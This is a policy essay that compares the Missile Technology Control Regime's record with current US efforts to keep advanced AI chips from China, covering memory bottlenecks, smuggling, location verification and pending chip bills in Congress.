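Taiwan is a good test of whether programs ended because threats disappeared. In 1990 it gave up a satellite launcher that could have doubled as a missile, although China still claimed the island. Taiwan relied on American arms, and American diplomats had also argued that the launcher would lose money. It then turned to cruise missiles, which is why Spector counts it among the states with powerful missiles.

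South Korea also faced a continuing threat. In 2001 it agreed with the United States to keep its offensive missiles below 300 km in range, and it joined the MTCR that year after winning assurances that it could build larger space rockets. The two governments raised the limit to 800 km in October 2012. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* notes that this is beyond the regime's guidelines. In 2021, as North Korea's arsenal grew, Washington agreed to drop the limits. The original 300 km figure came from the MTCR, but the alliance made the limits possible, and they lasted only as long as both allies wanted them.

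South Africa's satellite launcher is a better test of American pressure than its missile, because the country could have kept a civilian rocket after giving up the bomb and ending apartheid. According to Spector, the United States would support South Africa's entry to the MTCR only if it ended launcher programs that it could convert to military use. Brazil joined in the same year as South Africa and kept its launcher. South Africa's launcher would probably have lost money, so the American condition may only have tipped a decision that was already close.

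Libya promised in 2003, the year of the American-led invasion of Iraq, to eliminate its Category I missiles, but the elimination was not complete until after Gaddafi's fall in 2011. Gaddafi had less to give up because he had largely failed to get the much better missiles he wanted, including Condor II. Denying him those missiles earlier may have mattered more than the promise.

All four governments wanted protection, trade or acceptance from the United States, so critics can fairly say that these cases were easy. Karp replies that every success took concerted effort, and that Brazil and South Korea joined only after negotiators had adapted the rules to suit them. That shows success was not automatic, but not that the same effort would work on a government that wants little from Washington.

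The failures fit the same pattern, except for Israel. Spector describes the regime's most serious setbacks as the growth of missile forces in Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and, before it joined, India. Iran and North Korea had little American trade or aid to lose. Israel relied heavily on American help, but the United States did not use that leverage to make it give up missiles. American organisations helped Israel develop the Arrow, a defensive interceptor whose range and payload, Sidhu says, exceed the MTCR's threshold.

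### How buyers adapted

Most buyers adapted in roughly the same order. A government that was refused a sale first looked for another seller, as Saudi Arabia did when it turned to China. If nobody would sell a complete missile, it bought smaller parts, materials and machine tools. Once officials knew the buyer, it ordered through front companies and third countries. Karp cites American diplomatic cables alleging that Chinese graphite vanes, which steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, were still reaching Iran through North Korea in 2010.

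Home production usually came last because it takes longest, and it is the hardest step to undo. A buyer that can make its own missiles can also sell them, as North Korea did with its copied Scuds. Denying exports is therefore most useful early, while the buyer still needs whole engines or guidance sets. Later, it affects how fast the program advances. Karp reports that Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile expert, believed Iran's industry had already passed the point at which export controls could stop its progress.

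Delay is still useful if others use the time. Karp says slower programs gave neighbouring countries a chance to adjust. But the same amount of denial now delays programs less than it used to. According to Alberque and Wright, many more countries have mastered solid propellants, small jet engines and precise guidance. Some of these technologies are within reach of armed groups such as Yemen's Houthis.

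### What the regime leaves out

The regime's founders deliberately left a large gap in its rules. About a dozen countries already had Soviet Scuds in 1987, and Karp says that the negotiators had given up on stopping their spread and wrote the rules to avoid the issue. Scud technology then became the regime's most difficult problem, and buyers who could not get a Condor could still get a Scud.

The gap for cruise missiles opened more gradually. Spector points out that the 1987 guidelines covered cruise missiles and drones from the start, but many cruise missiles have payloads too small for Category I. They also share engines and navigation equipment with ordinary aircraft, and the leading members of the MTCR have used them in war since 1991, which makes it awkward for those members to tell other countries not to buy them. The Hague Code does not mention cruise missiles.

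Late reports of refusals weakened the rule against approving exports that another member had refused. All members must also agree before the regime can change its rules or admit a state. In October 2015 Italy vetoed India's application during an unrelated dispute over India's arrest of two Italian servicemen. India joined the following year.

Members can also reinterpret the rules on their own. From 2017 the United States asked its partners to relax the limits on large, slow drones, arguing that foreign competitors were taking the market, but the partners did not agree. In July 2020 the United States began treating drones that cannot fly faster than 800 km per hour as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much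 as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft.

A presidential memorandum of January 2025 had already directed agencies to support some exports of Category I missiles, drones and launchers to partners with strong controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*. These sales probably put few missiles in the hands of Iran or North Korea, but they will make it harder for Washington to object when China sells large drones. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that exceptions for drones could later justify exceptions for conventionally armed missiles.

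### The regime in 2026

Russia's membership in the MTCR became a serious problem after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, wrote in June 2026 that Russia was using its position in the MTCR and two similar groups to veto new items for their control lists. The best-documented vetoes are in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods.

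The MTCR still functions to some extent. Its members held plenary meetings in Switzerland in October 2022 and in Brazil a year later, and SIPRI (2026) reports that the export control groups still made small updates to their lists in 2025. According to NTI, the only change to the MTCR's annex in April 2024 concerned a technical note on iron alloys.

Governments can get around a veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement by discussing a proposed control there and then adopting it nationally, as several have done for quantum computers and some semiconductor technology. But a buyer can still go to a country that has not adopted the control.

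American interest has also declined. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back its contacts with foreign governments. China's application to join the MTCR remains stalled after more than twenty years. Bromley and Maletta suggest reviewing it, in the hope that membership would bring China's export controls back towards the common standards.

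Ford (2022) recommends nearly the opposite in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*. Ford, who ran nonproliferation policy at the State Department under President Trump, argues that the MTCR suits a world in which the great powers cooperate against small hostile states. He would add smaller groups of like-minded countries and set controls by destination. As a precedent, he cites COCOM, the Cold War committee whose members repeatedly adjusted its rules on China before disbanding it in 1994.

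Ford is right that the MTCR is a poor tool against a rival that belongs to it, but that weakness came more from enlargement than from the original design. The seven founders were all allies and could have agreed on measures against Moscow until they admitted Russia in 1995.

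## Which lessons carry over to AI chips

The missile cases suggest five lessons for governments that want to keep AI chips from China. Governments should concentrate on items that few companies can make, align suppliers and transit states, expect buyers to switch to new firms when officials name the old ones, verify goods after delivery, and offer something in return for compliance. Most of the evidence comes from buyers such as Argentina, Iraq and Iran, which had small industries and needed small quantities. China is a much stronger buyer, but it needs much larger quantities of a product that far fewer companies can make.

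### How AI chips differ from missile parts

Condor II drew on firms in at least six European countries, while the newest AI chips depend on a handful of companies, above all Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best chips. Even Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites.

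Chip buyers also need much larger quantities than missile programs do. Iraq's smuggled gyroscopes fitted on ordinary airline flights. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a laboratory that relies on smuggling needs many shipments. That gives officials more chances to detect the smuggling, but they have to distinguish those shipments from lawful sales of almost six million Nvidia chips a year.

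AI chips also lose their value much faster than rocket engines. Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and about a seventh that of Nvidia's current B300. Officials have to enforce the embargo again for each generation of chips, but if only old chips get through, the controls have still partly worked.

Officials can remotely check an AI chip's approximate location, which they cannot do with a gyroscope, because the chip carries a cryptographic key that identifies it and normally runs on a network. The network also lets buyers rent remote access to chips in another country, which has no equivalent for missiles.

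The biggest limit on the comparison is that China is a major power with its own chip industry. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. In H100-equivalents, that is about 880,000, against 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the end of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, its output is only 6 percent of Nvidia's. H100-equivalents probably overstate Huawei's output, because its less mature software gets less out of the hardware than Nvidia's does.

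### Concentrate on items few can make

Refusing to sell the subsystems that are hardest to make has the best record against missile programs. For AI, the hardest items include chip components such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI processors need HBM, which is made of stacked memory layers that sit beside the processor and feed it data through thousands of tiny connections. This memory is scarce in China, as Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's likely 2026 production shows.

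| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign HBM, and only a sixth use Chinese HBM. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than ten million stacks. Russia similarly stocked up on Dutch chips before it invaded Ukraine. China had longer to do so, because the United States restricted finished AI chips in October 2022 but did not control their memory for another two years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) quotes an industry analyst who blames that gap for China's massive purchases of HBM.

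Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei might make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

This advantage will shrink as Chinese memory makers expand. On optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei is also designing around the shortage. Its 950PR chip uses slower memory because it handles the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed, and Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192 weak chips into a single system.

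China has gone further in replacing American chips for running AI models than for training them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now runs its V4 model on Huawei hardware, and demand has pushed up the price of Huawei's 950PR chip by about 20 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

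This lesson therefore carries over well, for at least a few years. It implies that the United States should guard memory and chipmaking machines at least as closely as finished chips, and restrict all of them at the same time, because buyers can stockpile whatever the first rule leaves out.

### Align suppliers and transit states

In the 1980s the Soviet Union wanted advanced milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company. Lind and Mastanduno write that Toshiba refused until it learned that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar equipment. Toshiba and a Norwegian firm then sold machines that the Soviets used to make submarine propellers too quiet for NATO to track. Japan, France and Norway all belonged to COCOM, the Cold War export control committee. The MTCR's "no undercut" rule is meant to prevent the same chain of events.

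Chip controls need this kind of agreement less than missile controls did, because American law covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But two of the most important makers of chipmaking machines, ASML and Tokyo Electron, are Dutch and Japanese, and Washington has had to negotiate with both governments. A bill now before Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of these companies' machines in China and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Negotiators have already softened the bill, which would now require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines instead of banning the servicing outright.

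Lind and Mastanduno expect more disputes of this kind. The United States has more at stake than its European and East Asian allies in the military contest with China, but less in trade with China. Beijing can also make cooperation harder for the allies. In July 2026, it denounced the plan to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

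Transit states such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand do not make Nvidia's chips, so their position is closer to that of Jordan, which intercepted about half of Iraq's gyroscopes after an intelligence tip. Singapore has charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for DeepSeek, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. These governments can act under their own laws once they know what to look for, but they have little reason to search unprompted because they earn money from the data-centre trade.

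The American licence requirement of November 2026 does part of this work without them, but only local customs officers can stop servers from being re-exported. Smugglers have also used India and Vietnam, so the United States will probably need help from a changing list of countries.

### Expect buyers to replace named firms

By late November 2026, the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms while federal investigators looked into whether chips had been illegally rerouted (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). The cases of Karl Lee and Emily Liu suggest that other firms will replace any of the seven that were rerouting chips.

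Suppose, for illustration, that a front company sends 20 shipments of servers and officials have a 10 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 escape is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent, so officials have about an 88 percent chance of catching the company at least once. But on average they catch only two shipments, so 90 percent of the goods arrive.

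The result then depends on how officials respond to the first catch. If they spend a year preparing an indictment while the company keeps shipping, 18 shipments arrive on average. If they immediately stop all its trade, only about eight do. But acting quickly helps only if a front company is hard to replace. If the smugglers can open a new one the next day, they lose one shipment in ten however fast officials act.

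Front companies should cost more to replace in the chip trade than they did in Lee's graphite trade. A company that claims to need thousands of AI servers should have a building, a large power supply and paying customers, and officials can ask to see all three. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that exporters search corporate filings for hidden owners and compare a buyer's declared use with its actual line of business. They also suggest that independent auditors accredited by BIS check whether exporters have done this. BIS has not yet set up an accreditation system.

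Exporters currently have limited reason to look so closely. Under American rules, Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. They must ask questions when they see suspicious signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Pressure on distributors would be useful because a few large ones supply many small, scattered resellers. Officials could hold those large distributors responsible for checking the resellers, much as threats made banks check Russia's suppliers.

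### Verify after delivery

UN inspectors could visit Iraq's factories because Iraq had lost a war. A chip buyer in Malaysia is under no such compulsion, but it wants more chips, so the seller can make verification a condition of sale. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that officials currently have no reliable way to know where chips end up after export.

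Most proposals for location verification rely on signal delay. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip from a known location. The chip signs its reply with its secret key, which proves the reply came from that chip, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 100 km. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or an indirect cable route can also cause delay.

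*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, concluded that software alone could verify chips' locations in the near future. Researchers have already shown a basic version on the H100. Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly starting with Blackwell, the generation after the H100. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can track the processors for American audits.

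Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The main costs are probably keeping records and following up leads. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the total cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

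The largest shortcoming is that a chip can respond only after its owner installs it and connects it to a network. Company-1 allegedly diverted its servers before using them, and a server that goes straight from a warehouse to China might never respond. A missing response could still expose the diversion, but only if someone has recorded where each chip should be and when it should have started responding. CSET therefore recommends that a single body be responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after resales. Owners in China would also have no reason to install the new software on chips they already have.

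Determined adversaries may be able to distort the timing of messages or break into the landmarks. A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a sound argument against relying on location alone, but a weaker one against the checks themselves, because finding a chip in Shenzhen would be evidence of diversion whoever was using it.

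Inspections can reveal some things that timing cannot, but they can be staged, and not only with replica servers. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the company's representatives in advance and look for tampered labels. A powered-on chip can also prove its identity with its key, which a replica cannot do.

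Remote inspections cost less but are easier to fake, since AI can now generate convincing live video. An auditor can make this harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Another proposal would avoid site visits by having officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The extra work for owners would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one American centre with 1,056 chips. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

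These checks all depend on good records. BIS knows how many chips exporters have declared for a customer, but it generally does not require buyers to keep inventories of what they still have, so an inspector may not know how many machines to expect. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, more than double its recent budget, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap in resources. They suggest using signal-delay checks on all chips, following up anomalies by video, and saving site visits for the riskiest cases.

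If such measures had halved smuggling, China would have had about 330,000 fewer H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a reduction of about a sixth. It had about 2 million, of which smugglers had supplied about 660,000 on Epoch AI's median estimate. Across Epoch AI's interval, with the same lawful supply, the reduction would be 9 to 27 percent.

A loss of 330,000 H100-equivalents equals about four and a half months of Huawei's 2026 output, or five days of Nvidia's. The real loss would have been smaller, because some buyers would have rented chips abroad instead. Better enforcement is worthwhile at that scale, especially if it costs only tens of millions of dollars a year, but it would not decide the contest by itself.

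### Offer something for compliance

Argentina gave up a missile for debt relief and better relations with Washington. The United States has nothing comparable to offer China for giving up advanced AI, which Beijing probably values at least as much as India valued its Agni missile. American officials have also rarely asked China to give it up in return for concessions. In 2025, the Trump administration lifted its restriction on the H20 chip, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.

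Officials have also defended selling chips to China as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, find that sales of the H200 help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term but do not seem to have slowed China's push to replace American chips. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its most recent quarter.

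Offers would probably work better on transit states and data-centre owners, which want American chips and gain much less from diversion than smugglers do. The closest model is the MTCR's bargain with Brazil, which accepted export controls in return for access to technology. BIS already does this on a small scale. Data centres it approves in advance can receive chips without a licence for each sale, but they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The United States could extend such terms to a whole country that inspects its data centres and shares its customs data.

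Incentives might still help bring China into a narrower, mutual agreement to limit particular uses of AI. Such an agreement would need ways to check compliance, and Avellar and Grunewald argue that the methods they propose for export controls could also be used for this. China would have to accept inspection of its own data centres, which it has no reason to do while the checks serve only to deny it chips.

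### The chip bills in Congress

Congress is considering three chip bills as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed and that the full text could appear within days. None had become law at that point.

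The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, while the AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The AI Overwatch Act also covers remote access to chips in foreign data centres and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill would make it harder for a president to trade chip sales for minerals, as happened with the H20.

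The Chip Security Act concerns verification. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. On-site audits, inventories or signal checks could all qualify. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls the audits "periodic" and does not require them to be unannounced. The Supermicro case suggests that this is a serious flaw, though the department could fix it in its regulations.

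Chip companies have fought the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's new requirement that cloud companies install tracking software supports Foster's account.

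The industry's other main objection is that foreign customers will distrust chips that report on their users and buy Huawei's instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's processors. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the software would confirm a chip's approximate region and could not detect what the chip was computing. Some customers may not believe that, but they would have few alternatives in the next few years because Huawei's expected output is small and Chinese buyers are already competing for it.

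Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also told Transformer that verification makes sense only if the American government still wants to restrict China's access to chips. Tracking a chip would matter little if Nvidia could sell that model to China openly.

### The objection from the Cold War

Lind and Mastanduno doubt that American controls on China will have much lasting effect. They think COCOM is a better guide than the more optimistic accounts of American control over key technologies, because it struggled even under easier conditions. Its members faced a common military threat and traded little with the Soviet Union. Even so, the list of controlled goods kept growing, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s, and American attempts to punish foreign firms caused crises with allies.

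The Soviet Union also got much of what it wanted. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB officers were collecting foreign technology. Using documents from a defector, the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviets stayed behind mainly because their economy was bad at absorbing what they acquired. China is much better at this, as Huawei showed when it recovered from American sanctions.

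COCOM may have had some effect. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had helped give the United States a lead of two to five years. A delay that long has limited value for missiles, because a missile acquired five years late can still destroy the same city.

A similar delay in computing power may set a country back further. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. At that rate, a country two years behind has less than a quarter as much new computing power as the leader. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an earlier Council on Foreign Relations comparison of the two companies' plans, found that the gap between their best chips would widen from about five times to seventeen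 times by 2027. The Soviet Union was catching up in microelectronics while COCOM's controls were in force, but on these forecasts Huawei is not catching up with Nvidia.

The comparison assumes that the amount of computing power matters, which Lind and Mastanduno dispute. The Soviet Union was a dangerous rival for decades with inferior technology, and China may need only AI that is good enough for military use. They are probably right about weapons that run a small model, since a modest supply of chips would be enough. The argument for delay is stronger for training the most capable models and running them at large scale, because a laboratory with a quarter of the chips has to train smaller models, wait longer or serve fewer users.

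A lead in computing power also has to last long enough to be useful. Their most convincing evidence on that point is that the American government took only four months in 2025 to restrict the H20, use the restriction in bargaining and lift it.
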